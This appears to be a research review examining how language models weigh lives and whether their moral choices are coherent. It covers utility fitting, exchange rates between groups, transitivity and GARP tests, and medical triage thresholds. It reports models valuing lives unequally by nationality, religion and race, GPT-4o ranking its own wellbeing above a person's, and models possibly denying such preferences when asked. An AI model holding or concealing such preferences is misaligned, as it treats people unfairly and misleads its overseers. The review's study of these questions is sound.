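### How well the utilities fit

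Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on pairs left out of the fitting. GPT-4o chose the outcome with the higher utility in 92.0 percent of these pairs. When the researchers fitted utilities to random answers instead, the figure was 50.3 percent, so GPT-4o's answers contain a stable ranking. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, had better-fitting utilities and violated transitivity less often.

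The 92 percent figure is weak evidence about how models treat numbers, because the outcomes range from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and a chooser can rank those without weighing quantities carefully. A critic who reran the released code found that the fit sometimes ranked receiving $600,000 above receiving $800,000. Mazeika replied that noisy data will swap some nearby amounts, and that comparing every pair mostly puts them in order. This is plausible, but it means the fitted utilities are least reliable for close numbers such as 100 and 104, where the ratio rule and the net-benefit rule differ most.

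Models' choices can also depend on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and this made the utilities much better at predicting other choices. But averaging would also help if the models just had a habit of picking one letter, because it would cancel out the habit. Adding a "no preference" option would help separate these explanations. The difference matters because averaging treats a model that answers "A" in both orders as indifferent between five people and four, which flattens its utility curve.

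The evidence for a logarithmic curve is weaker than it looks. Mazeika and colleagues leave out any group for which the mean squared error (the average squared gap between the utilities and the curve) is above 0.05, so every group they report fits well because the poor fits were removed. The cut-off is also lenient when utilities rise only a little. Suppose that every life adds the same amount, and that saving 1,000 people is worth 0.9 more than saving one, on a scale where utilities run from about −3 to 3. With tests at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people, the best logarithmic curve would have an error of about 0.046, so a model that counted every life equally would still meet the cut-off for a logarithmic fit.

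The paper also includes plots in which logarithmic curves follow GPT-4o's utilities very closely. This is better evidence than passing the cut-off, but the plots show amounts of wellbeing given to particular individuals rather than numbers of people saved.

A smooth curve can also hide a sudden switch in a model's choices. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) gave models trade-offs specific to AI systems and found that coherent preferences were rare. It sorted the models' behaviour into four patterns: adaptive, threshold-based, weak trade-off and no trade-off. A smooth curve fitted to threshold-based choices would make it look as if the model valued each extra unit a little less than the one before.

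### What a logarithm implies about lives

If the value of N lives is a ln N + b, going from 1 life to 10 adds as much value as going from 100 to 1,000. The first step saves 9 more people and the second saves 900, so each person in the second step counts for a hundredth as much on average.

If a is 1 and every outcome has a variance of 1, the formula for P predicts that the chooser will prefer saving five people over one in 87 percent of replies, two over one in 69 percent, 14 over ten in 59 percent and 104 over 100 in 51 percent. These percentages are close to those of the ratio chooser in the prediction grid. They depend only on the ratio between the two numbers of people because the variance is the same for every outcome. If the variance grew with the number of people, the percentages would also depend on the total at stake.

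Like any form of compression, the logarithm affects a model's choices only when the model sometimes picks the smaller number or when the outcomes are uncertain. Gambles are therefore a good test. A chooser has the expected-utility property if she values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. A logarithmic chooser with this property values an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000 people at (ln 10 + ln 1,000)/2 = ln 100, so she is indifferent between the gamble and saving 100 people for certain. The gamble saves 505 people on average, so a utilitarian would take it over any certain rescue of fewer than 505. The logarithmic chooser would rather save 101 for certain, which saves 404 fewer people on average than the gamble.

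Mazeika and colleagues tested this property with gambles such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They compared each gamble's fitted utility with the average utility of its outcomes, and the gap was smaller for models with higher MMLU scores (correlation −0.87). The trend was weaker when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, as with the possible winners of an election. Stronger models therefore tend to come closer to the property, but these trends don't establish that any model has it exactly, and neither example involves lives.

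A logarithmic utility curve can't hold near zero, because ln N falls without limit as N approaches zero. The curve would make any chance of saving nobody infinitely bad. A chooser who followed it would save one person for certain rather than accept a 99.9 percent chance of saving a million. Presumably no model behaves like this, so the curve must take another shape for small numbers. Researchers could find where it changes by offering a model gambles with a small chance of saving nobody.

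Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether models act on their utilities when they answer in their own words. For example, they asked which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire, and compared its answer with the utilities it assigned to saving each painting. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is probably well above chance, since there were several options, but many answers still didn't match the utilities. Critics also objected that a model answering a hypothetical question isn't taking any action. Mazeika replied that, for a language model, saying something is in effect doing it.

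### Exchange rates between groups

An exchange rate is how many units of one outcome a chooser treats as equal to a given amount of another. Suppose saving N₁ people from one group is as good as saving N₂ from another. Then

a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ = a₂ ln N₂ + b₂

Solving for N₂ gives

N₂ = e^((b₁ − b₂)/a₂) × N₁^(a₁/a₂)

If both groups have the same slope, the exponent on N₁ is 1, so N₂ is a fixed multiple of N₁. If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on how many people are involved, even if saving one person is worth the same in both groups. The table shows this for b₁ = b₂, a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1.2.

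| Lives in group 1 | Equally valued number in group 2 | Group 1 lives per group 2 life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 |

This chooser values the groups equally when one life is at stake in each, but values one group ten times as highly when a million lives are at stake in each. A single published exchange rate therefore means little unless the slopes are equal or the number of lives is stated.

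Logarithmic curves with equal slopes but different values of b are compatible with counting lives consistently, though not impartially. Consider a chooser who gives every life in a group the same weight w, which can differ between groups, so that N lives are worth wN. Since ln(wN) equals ln N + ln w, she ranks all certain rescues exactly as a chooser whose logarithmic curves share a slope and differ in b. Counting each life equally requires the two groups to have the same slope and the same b.

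With a shared slope a, the exchange rate is e^((b₁ − b₂)/a), so it depends on both how strongly the model responds to numbers and how it values the groups. Suppose saving one person from the first group has a utility 0.5 higher than saving one from the second. If a is 1, one life in the first group is worth about 1.6 in the second. If a is 0.25, it is worth about 7.4, and if a is 0.1, about 148. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a modest preference between groups combined with near-indifference to how many people are saved.

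Mazeika and colleagues report in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives from the United States for one from Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. In a separate comparison, it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They add that a model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

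Differences in remaining life expectancy couldn't explain a ten-to-one rate between Americans and Japanese. If the rates describe what GPT-4o would do with lives at stake, it is very far from counting those lives equally.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their method gives stable utilities by translating the questions into six other languages, rewording them, adding typos and changing the labels. The utilities from these versions correlated strongly for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But a strong correlation across very different outcomes doesn't guarantee stable exchange rates. If a is 0.3, raising one group's b by 0.3 multiplies its exchange rate by e, or about 2.7. The same change would hardly affect a correlation between lists of utilities that run from −3 to 3.

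### News or a choice?

The original prompt presents two "observations about the state of the world" without stating that the people in the other option will die. Critics argued that a model may therefore compare two pieces of news instead of deciding whom to save.

Suppose someone is asked whether she would rather hear that 1,000 Nigerians or 1,000 Americans have recovered from malaria. She would also learn from the news about Americans that the United States had an unusual outbreak, so she might prefer the news about Nigerians without valuing Nigerian lives more. Mazeika replied that this doesn't affect his experiment, because people everywhere die of terminal illnesses and the prompt therefore implies nothing new about either country. The critic thought a milder form of the problem would remain.

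To test the objection, the critic reran the experiment with both outcomes spelled out. The choice between "600 Christians are saved" and "500 Muslims are saved" became a choice between "600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die" and "500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die". A model that had already read the original options as mutually exclusive should answer both versions the same way, but GPT-4o's exchange rates shrank sharply.

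| Exchange rate, GPT-4o | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| US lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, so the preferences may be real, but their size depends heavily on the wording. It's also unclear what the rewording changed. The new options mention each number twice and say what happens to everyone, which may have made GPT-4o respond more strongly to the numbers. That would make the utility curves steeper, which would shrink every exchange rate even if the gap between the groups stayed the same.

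Mazeika gave two answers that are hard to reconcile. He first said the researchers had deliberately avoided making the options exclusive, because they wanted the model to compare each outcome with an assumed baseline. He wouldn't expect the same utilities from prompts that state the deaths, because those prompts describe different states of the world. He later said the prompts did make the options exclusive, because they described people "who would otherwise die." The critic pointed out that the published plot seemed to come from a run without that phrase.

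The first answer is a reasonable defence of the method, but it weakens the headline claim. If GPT-4o compared states of the world, the results don't show that it would give up ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues list a related limitation in the conference version of their study. Each model uses its own baseline, so a model whose baseline already included a cure for cancer might place little value on news of one. They report seeing little distortion from this in practice.

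Another critic objected that the phrase "willing to trade off" suggests GPT-4o would recommend sacrificing almost ten Americans to save one Japanese person in a war, or would use such weights when comparing charities. A researcher could test this by putting the model in simulated versions of those situations and changing people's nationalities. Mazeika answered that preferences about hypothetical cases matter anyway, just as we would worry about someone who said he hated people from a certain country even if he hadn't hurt anyone. That is a good reason to study the preferences, but it doesn't show that the model would use the same weights when making decisions.

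Mazeika also conceded that models have no single utility function. He said that letting a model reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, and that his team would soon add this result to the paper. The main text of the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Utility Engineering* summarises the exchange rates without mentioning any effect of reasoning, so his remark is weak evidence for the claim. The effect would fit with Samway and colleagues' finding that models facing self-driving car dilemmas favoured the larger group more when they reasoned before deciding. If reasoning does bring the rates close to 1, the original curves describe a model's quick answers and would be a poor guide to how it handles a decision it can think through.

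### The same experiment on newer models

In October 2025, the pseudonymous writer Arctotherium reran the exchange-rate experiment on newer models, using groups defined by race, sex, religion and immigration status. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that saving a white person from terminal illness was worth about an eighth as much as saving a Black person, and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5's choices implied almost equal values for every racial group except white people, whose value was about a twentieth of the others'. Grok 4 Fast was the only model in the rerun whose implied values were roughly equal across both race and sex.

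The large rates were therefore not unique to GPT-4o, although they varied widely between models. But the rerun used much the same method, so the doubts about the original wording apply to it too. A twentyfold rate might shrink, as GPT-4o's rates did, if the prompt said who would die. The source of the original study's best-known figure, about 20 American lives to one Nigerian life, is also disputed. Arctotherium (2025) traced it to prompts about deaths, while the critic who spelled out both outcomes reproduced what appeared to be the same plot from prompts about people saved from terminal illness.

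One result of the rerun suggests that the models respond to a group's name as much as to the people in it. Among the groups related to immigration, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" most and "illegal aliens" second least. The two phrases describe largely the same people, and no moral rule could give a life a different value because of the name the prompt uses. The model might have picked up the difference from its training data, because the phrases appear in very different kinds of writing. The fitted curve for either phrase could look smooth, so the inconsistency shows only when the two are compared.

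### Trade-offs within a life

A more recent study, *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), compares a model's trade-offs directly with people's. The researchers gave pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans. Each story described someone's work, family, income and death over several paragraphs. The researchers asked people, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" and prompted the model to choose as a person would.

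The study used 28 basic stories and varied the numbers in them at random. The person in each story died between the ages of 60 and 90, and the household income was between two thirds and four thirds of a typical figure for the occupation. Some versions also mentioned hardship at work or good health. This produced 21,270 different pairs. Because income and age at death varied independently, the choices show how much income people would give up for another year of life, which is also an exchange rate.

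GPT-5.4's choices predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Individual answers are noisy, so a model that always gave the most popular answer would also beat a single respondent. Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to separate noise from real differences between people. They estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority preference in 86 to 92 percent of pairs.

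The exchange rates are more relevant to whether models can weigh quantities. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning first, its choices implied yearly dollar values for a longer life and for avoiding hardship at work that were within 50 percent of the human values. These differences were not statistically significant, but 50 percent is a wide margin, and the study measured only these two features precisely enough to compare. Even so, the model had to find the numbers in long stories full of other details, and it gave them about the same weight as people did.

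GPT-5.4 can't have copied the answers from published results, because the researchers collected its choices before publishing the human ones. It may still have learned the trade-offs from what people write about their lives, which would count as a success because the aim was to predict human preferences. Because GPT-5.4 was asked to choose as a person, the study doesn't show what trade-offs it would make without that instruction.

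It also doesn't show whether the model's trade-offs stay the same over a wide range of numbers. Within each story, the highest possible income was only twice the lowest. A logarithmic curve and a straight line are nearly the same over that range. The logarithmic curve puts the middle income 58 percent of the way up in value, while the straight line puts it at 50 percent. The curves in *Utility Engineering* cover much larger ranges but, unlike the life stories, have no human answers for comparison.

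### From good news to sacrifice

Nobody in the life stories or in the rescue prompts has to kill anyone. A person who would never push a man off a footbridge can still prefer hearing that five people survived to hearing that one did, so a utilitarian and an absolutist could have the same utility curve for lives saved. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that utilities alone don't fully describe values, because a utility function can represent a strict moral prohibition only if some outcomes have infinite value.

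The curve could still help predict answers to sacrificial dilemmas if researchers also measured how reluctant a model is to kill. Suppose this reluctance subtracts a fixed amount K from the value of acting. With a logarithmic curve, saving b people instead of c is worth a ln(b/c), so the model should act only if the ratio b/c exceeds e^(K/a), which is about 3 if K is 1.1 times a.

If each life instead added the same amount a, the model would act only if a(b − c) exceeded K. With this threshold on net benefit, the model would treat sacrificing one person to save five the same as sacrificing ten to save 14, since both save a net four lives. Two models equally reluctant to kill could thus disagree about sacrificing ten to save 14 because their curves for lives saved have different shapes. A researcher could estimate a from rescue choices and K from dilemmas with one victim, then check whether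 the two values together predict the model's answers in dilemmas with ten or a hundred victims.

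## Tests of whether models' moral choices are coherent at all

Fitting a curve to a model's choices assumes that the model weighs the options in some stable way. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no such weighing exists and the curve is misleading. Researchers can check for these cycles without picking a moral theory, because any consistent calculus, utilitarian or not, must produce choices that fit some ranking.

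### Ranking seven kinds of wrong

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests five models for such a ranking. The model saw two one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, labelled 1 and 2, and had to reply with the number of the morally worse one. Each act violates one of seven moral principles: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty or sanctity. In one set, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats (physical care), a man stops his wife from leaving home (liberty), and the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans (loyalty).

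Wasson and colleagues used six blocks of seven descriptions, running from severe violations to mild ones, and presented all 21 pairs in each block in both orders. Each of the five models therefore produced 12 choice sets, for a total of 60. The researchers measured the probabilities that each model gave to "1" and "2" as its first token, instead of sampling replies. This method can mislead when a model is likely to begin with something else, but here the two numbers together accounted for at least 98 percent of the probability on average in every model.

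Probabilistic choices can fit a ranking in more than one way, so Wasson and colleagues applied three tests. The weak utility model requires a single ranking in which the language model picks the higher-ranked violation in every pair at least half the time. The high certainty model raises that threshold to 90 percent.

The general random utility model assumes that a chooser draws one of several rankings at random for each answer. Suppose she draws equally often from the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy. She will pick x over y, y over z and z over x two thirds of the time each. Her majority choices form a cycle, so she fails the weak test, but she passes the random utility test because each answer follows one of the rankings. Someone who always picks x over y and y over z, but splits evenly between x and z, passes the weak test and fails the random utility test, because any ranking she could have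 drawn puts x above z.

The table shows how many of its 12 choice sets each model passed.

| Model | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Random mix of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

Thirty-six of the 60 sets passed the weak test, which is hard to pass by luck. If a coin toss settled each of the 21 pairs, only 0.24 percent of the resulting patterns would fit a ranking. Most of the failures were also narrow. Seven violations form 35 groups of three, and in 15 of the 24 failed sets only one of those groups was circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A). So 51 of the 60 sets had at most one circular group, compared with about 0.6 percent of coin-toss patterns.

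The choices are therefore far from random, but few of them are firm. Six of the eight sets that passed at 90 percent came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's choices usually formed a ranking, but none of its sets passed at 90 percent. Failing that test isn't necessarily a fault, because a single near-tie among the 21 pairs is enough to fail it, and a thoughtful person might well find two of the seven violations about equally bad.

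In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that anyone who claims a person's preferences are intransitive needs evidence beyond reasonable doubt. An apparent cycle in a person's preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) may be an accident of a small sample. Wasson and colleagues avoid that problem by reading the model's probabilities directly. But a cycle can still depend on a probability of 0.51 that a trivial change to the prompt would turn into 0.49.

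### Swapping the order

Swapping the order of two violations shouldn't change which one a model judges worse. When Wasson and colleagues compared both orders for each of the 30 combinations of model and block, either the ranking or the list of circles changed in 26. In eight, the model passed the weak test in one order and failed it in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with the same result in both orders for three of its six blocks.

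The count of 26 includes both small and large changes. In GPT-5.2's first block, only authority and sanctity swapped places. In Grok's fourth block, physical care fell from first to sixth.

The large changes have an odd pattern. In five blocks, Grok, Gemini or Llama had a ranking with the descriptions in either order, and each time the second ranking was almost exactly the reverse of the first. This would happen if the model gave the same number regardless of the order, or if the researchers had scored the reversed prompts the wrong way round for these three models. The published probabilities should make this easy to check. A scoring error wouldn't affect the totals of 36, 8 and 13, because a reversed ranking still counts as a ranking, but it would make the effect of order look much larger than it is.

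### The aggregation artifact

Researchers commonly average a model's answers over many questions before analysing them. To see how this affects the results, Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles and reran the tests. Four of the five models now passed both the weak test and the random one. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. Gemini passed the random test on its averages, although it had failed that test on all 12 of its separate sets.

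They call this an aggregation artifact. The mathematics supports this explanation, because an average of random mixes of rankings is itself a random mix of rankings. Averaging can therefore turn a fail on that test into a pass, but never the reverse. It also pulls probabilities towards one half, and if they all lie between one third and two thirds, no group of three can break the test's rule for such groups.

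Averaging can also turn choices that pass the weak test into choices that fail it. In one of their examples, a chooser picks x over y, y over z and x over z with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set, which fits the ranking xyz. In another set the probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fits yzx. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so the chooser now favors x over y, y over z and z over x, which no ranking fits.

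For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking in the averages matches none of the rankings in the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues say the same of GPT-5.2, but its ranking in the averages matches the one it gave in its fourth block, in both orders.

A consistent calculus has to be a rule that the model applies in each case, so a tendency across many cases is not enough. Averaging can still be defended as a way to find such a tendency, because each description is only a rough sample of its principle and psychologists normally use averages this way. There does seem to be a tendency here, since physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 separate rankings. It may partly be a tendency to respond to severity, because people rated the physical-care violations as worse than the loyalty violations in every block.

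The same thing can happen to a response curve. Suppose a model faces two stories at three ratios of lives saved to lives lost.

| | 2:1 | 5:1 | 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts in story A | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| Acts in story B | 40% | 30% | 90% |
| Average | 30% | 55% | 75% |

In each story, the model becomes less willing to act at some point where the trade-off has improved. Its average willingness across stories still rises smoothly, which makes it look as if the model weighs lives. LLaMA's text curve in the Moral Dilemma Simulation could hide such reversals because it pools many stories. The utilities in *Utility Engineering* could also hide them because they pool both orders of the options.

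### Putting prices on survey answers

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) tested 39 models from 2024 or earlier against the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which choices must satisfy for a utility function to explain them. Economists devised GARP for shoppers, who face prices and budgets, so Seror added both to the survey questions, which otherwise have neither.

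Each model rated five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including that it is acceptable to risk harming a few people if this will save many lives. In the first round, the model could give any ratings. In each of the next 160 rounds, it had to choose one of 100 sets of five ratings, each of which used exactly 12 points. In some rounds, for example, each step up the scale took two points for the first statement and one point for the others, so agreeing more with the first statement meant agreeing less with the rest. Other rounds took more points for a different statement, or took points for disagreement instead of agreement.

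Because the budgets overlap, a model's choices can contradict each other. Suppose it picks (3, 0, 2, 2, 2) when the first statement uses more points per unit. It could have picked (0, 3, 2, 2, 2) for only 9 points, so it seems to prefer the first set. If it then picks (0, 3, 2, 2, 2) when the second statement uses more points per unit, it seems to have the opposite preference, because (3, 0, 2, 2, 2) would have used only 9 points.

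The cheaper set was not on the list, since every option cost 12. The method still counts it as rejected because spending the whole budget should bring the model closer to its ideal ratings. But the list held only 100 randomly drawn options, so the best one might have been missing. Seror accepts that this could force even a consistent model into contradictory choices.

He therefore measures how serious the contradictions are with the critical cost efficiency index, which is the largest fraction of their original size to which all the budgets can shrink with no contradiction left. In the example it is 0.75, because with a budget of 9 the rejected set no longer counts as strictly cheaper than the chosen one. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1. For each model, Seror also generated 1,000 artificial sets of answers by picking at random from the same lists. A model passed at the 5 percent level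 if no more than 5 percent of the artificial sets scored as high as it did.

Seven of the 39 models passed at the 5 percent level, two of them also at the stricter 1 percent level. If all 39 had picked at random, about two would have passed at 5 percent, so some of the seven probably did more than guess, though it is less clear which. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that had rated every statement 0 in the free round, passed, while GPT-4o and the far larger Llama 3.1 405B failed. For 13 of the 37 models in the results table, more than half of the random sets scored at least as high as the model did. One Mistral model added a note to its answer that it had chosen at random because it had no personal preferences.

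The seven models that passed scored between 0.33 and 0.42, well short of 1, and Seror says they don't satisfy GARP itself. He regards the scores as a lower limit because the lists were short. He also estimated each model's ideal ratings, which for these seven all fell between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. The highest was GPT-4's 3.06 for the statement about risking harm to a few, which Seror takes as a hint of a more utilitarian outlook. This is weak evidence, because the budgets pull towards agreement and disagreement about equally, so random picks would presumably also give ideals near the middle.

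Other GARP tests have produced much higher scores. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a review of the field, describes a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. Its average scores were above 0.997. Those tasks had two goods and fairly few budgets, which leaves less room for contradiction than five statements and 160 rounds. Andrews also cites evidence that giving a model a professional role, such as "economist", makes it violate GARP substantially more. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the results of such tests as rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others.

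### Why both results can hold

Seror concludes that several models act as if they had roughly stable moral preferences, while Wasson and colleagues find mostly weak or unstable rankings. The studies used different models and tasks, but their conclusions differ mainly because Seror compares models with random choice and Wasson and colleagues compare them with a perfect ranking.

The two studies reach different verdicts mostly because they use different standards. At least 51 of the 60 choice sets in Wasson and colleagues' study would beat 99 percent of random patterns, so they would easily pass a test like Seror's. None of the models in Seror's results table would pass an exact test, because each model's choices contain at least one contradiction. Both sets of results fit models that have rough moral tendencies but no fixed scale.

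### Reasoning first, and comparing amounts

Wasson and colleagues ran every model with reasoning mode off, because they couldn't read the probabilities once a model started reasoning. Reasoning might well have made the models' choices more coherent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models followed the axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, more often when allowed to reason first, although the tests weren't about moral choices.

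Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested how reasoning affects models' choices between outcomes taken from *Utility Engineering*. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. The seven comparisons with each alternative passed if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

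| Model | Series passed without reasoning | Series passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped at every size, and the smallest model with reasoning did about as well as the largest. Even in the best result, a quarter of the series had a reversal. Some of these reversals are probably trivial, because any dip counts as a failure and each point is based on 20 replies, so one different reply moves it by five percentage points. But the test is also lenient, since a model that always picks the fixed alternative passes without responding to the improvements.

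This is close to the test needed for a response curve, except that the outcomes improve instead of the ratios. However, Ajayi and colleagues left out categories in which an outcome could improve only in quantity. Wasson and colleagues compared kinds of violation, and Seror compared degrees of agreement. None of the three studies shows whether a model can rank five, ten and fourteen deaths.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) gives some reason to expect more coherent choices when the options are numerical. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models answered with a single token and no reasoning, much as in Wasson and colleagues' study, yet their rankings were transitive or very nearly so. A sacrificial dilemma also involves two numbers, lives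 saved and lives lost, so it may be more like trading return against risk than like comparing a cruel boy with a disloyal ambassador.

In the investment choices, moving an option to a different place in the list still changed how strongly a model preferred it, and so did adding a third option that was plainly worse than one of the others. Buchanan and Foster found that the order of preference mostly stayed the same and that the instability appeared only when a model was nearly indifferent. If the same holds for lives, a model's answers will be steady when it strongly prefers one option, but near the middle of its response curve, where researchers look for its threshold, they will depend on how the options are presented.

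### Coherent choices and bad values

A model can pass all of these tests with terrible values. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the order of the descriptions in Grok's first block, Grok's published ranking put the ambassador's joke about Americans as the worst of the seven wrongs and the man who stops his wife from leaving home as the least bad. This set passed all three tests, including the one that requires 90 percent certainty in every pair. The ranking may be Grok's own or the result of a scoring error, but the tests could not detect a problem in either case.

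Andrews makes the same point about GARP. Many different utility functions can usually explain choices that pass, and none of them has to be good, so a model that always chose the outcome with the most deaths would pass.

A failed coherence test can also be hard to interpret. If a model's pairwise comparisons of graffiti on a courthouse, an insult to an amputee and a joke about Americans form a cycle, it has no stable scale for those three wrongs. It might still count lives reliably, because comparing numbers of deaths doesn't require weighing authority against loyalty.

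None of the GARP tests that Andrews reviews varies the number of people who live or die. The war dilemma that Guzmán and colleagues gave to people would fill this gap and allow comparison with human results. Andrews recommends asking each question in several wordings and counting contradictions between the wordings as real contradictions. A test using the war dilemma would therefore mix wordings and option orders within one set of answers, so that a model could pass only if it kept the same exchange rate between soldiers and civilians whatever the wording or order.

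## Decisions in which the cost ratio is stated as a number

In most of the experiments so far, researchers had to infer from a model's answers how it weighs one harm against another. If they state the weights in the prompt, they can compare each answer with the exact correct answer. The best examples come from medicine, where a decision can go wrong in two ways and one mistake is usually worse than the other.

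### From a cost ratio to a threshold

Suppose someone describes his symptoms to a chatbot and asks whether he should go to the emergency department. The chatbot might send him when he doesn't need emergency care (a false positive), or fail to send him when he does (a false negative). The cost ratio, r, is the number of needless referrals that would be as bad as one missed emergency.

Let p be the probability that he needs emergency care. If the chatbot refers him, the expected cost is 1 − p, the probability that the referral is needless. If it doesn't, the expected cost is pr. Referring him is better when pr exceeds 1 − p. Adding p to both sides gives p(1 + r) > 1, so the chatbot should refer him when

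p > 1/(1 + r)

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes a 58-year-old former smoker who passed red urine once this morning, without pain, and now feels fine. Suppose a model estimates a 0.12 probability that he needs emergency care. The table shows what the model should do at five cost ratios.

| Cost ratio r | Threshold 1/(1 + r) | Expected cost of referring | Expected cost of not referring | Better decision |
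|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.012 | Don't refer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Don't refer |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.60 | Don't refer |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.88 | 1.20 | Refer |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 12 | Refer |

The man's symptoms are the same in every row. The decision changes between ratios of 5 and 10 because the threshold falls from above 0.12 to below it.

Multiplying both costs by the same number doesn't change the threshold. One example in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) has costs of 100 and 500, which give a threshold of 1/6, just as costs of 1 and 5 would. Some of the prompts leave out one or both costs and ask the model to identify what is missing, because one cost alone doesn't determine a threshold. An ordinary sacrificial dilemma is also incomplete, because it gives the numbers of people but not how much worse it is to kill someone than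 to let someone die, if it is worse at all. A model has to make some assumption about this, and the utilitarian assumption is that the two deaths count equally.

### Seven ratios and 1,248 patients

Yamin and colleagues took their cases from an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for medical questions. Clinicians wrote the cases, and each came in 16 versions that differed in details such as the patient's race and sex. The 1,248 vignettes therefore cover 78 distinct cases.

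The researchers gave the vignettes to six models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Fable 5 and two versions of DeepSeek V4. Each model ran at three levels of reasoning. In one query, it estimated the probability that the patient needed emergency care. In separate queries, it answered a yes-or-no question about whether the patient should go to the emergency department now. One version of this question gave no costs, and seven others stated a cost ratio of 0.01, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 5, 10 or 100.

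Separating the queries lets the researchers calculate the ratio implied by a model's decisions. For each model and each version of the prompt, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the yes-or-no decisions, with the model's own probability estimates on the horizontal axis. The model's threshold, m, is the probability at which the curve crosses one half, and solving m = 1/(1 + r) for the ratio r gives r = (1 − m)/m. A model that starts referring patients at a probability of 0.25 behaves as if a missed emergency were three times as bad as a needless referral. If it had been told to use a ratio of 10, it would be referring too few patients.

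This design avoids a problem with the trolley experiments, in which a model might decline to act because it doubts the rescue would work. Here the researchers ask for the model's probabilities separately. The model's medical knowledge also doesn't affect the comparison, because a model can apply the stated ratio correctly even if its probabilities are badly wrong.

GPT-5.4 followed the stated ratios closely at every reasoning level, including minimal. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models also followed them closely across most of the range when they reasoned first. With reasoning off, their implied ratios hardly changed and stayed high whatever ratio the prompt stated. The two Claude models' implied ratios rose and fell with the stated ones at every reasoning level, but not by enough, especially when the stated ratio was very high or very low.

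Difficulty with the formula probably doesn't explain why some models hardly responded to the costs. In another set of prompts, the researchers left out the costs and stated the threshold directly, for example by telling the model to answer yes if the probability was at least 0.09. The results were similar. As the stated threshold rose from 0.09 to 0.91, the thresholds implied by the models' decisions mostly stayed within a narrow, low range when reasoning was off.

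There are at least two other explanations. First, a model that answers without reasoning has to estimate a probability and compare it with the threshold before it writes anything. Second, its training may have made it reluctant to tell someone with worrying symptoms to stay at home. The second explanation fits the direction of the errors, since these models kept referring patients even when the prompt described a needless referral as ten times as bad as a missed emergency. A researcher could test it by keeping the probabilities and the cost ratio the same but replacing the patient with a machine that may need repair.

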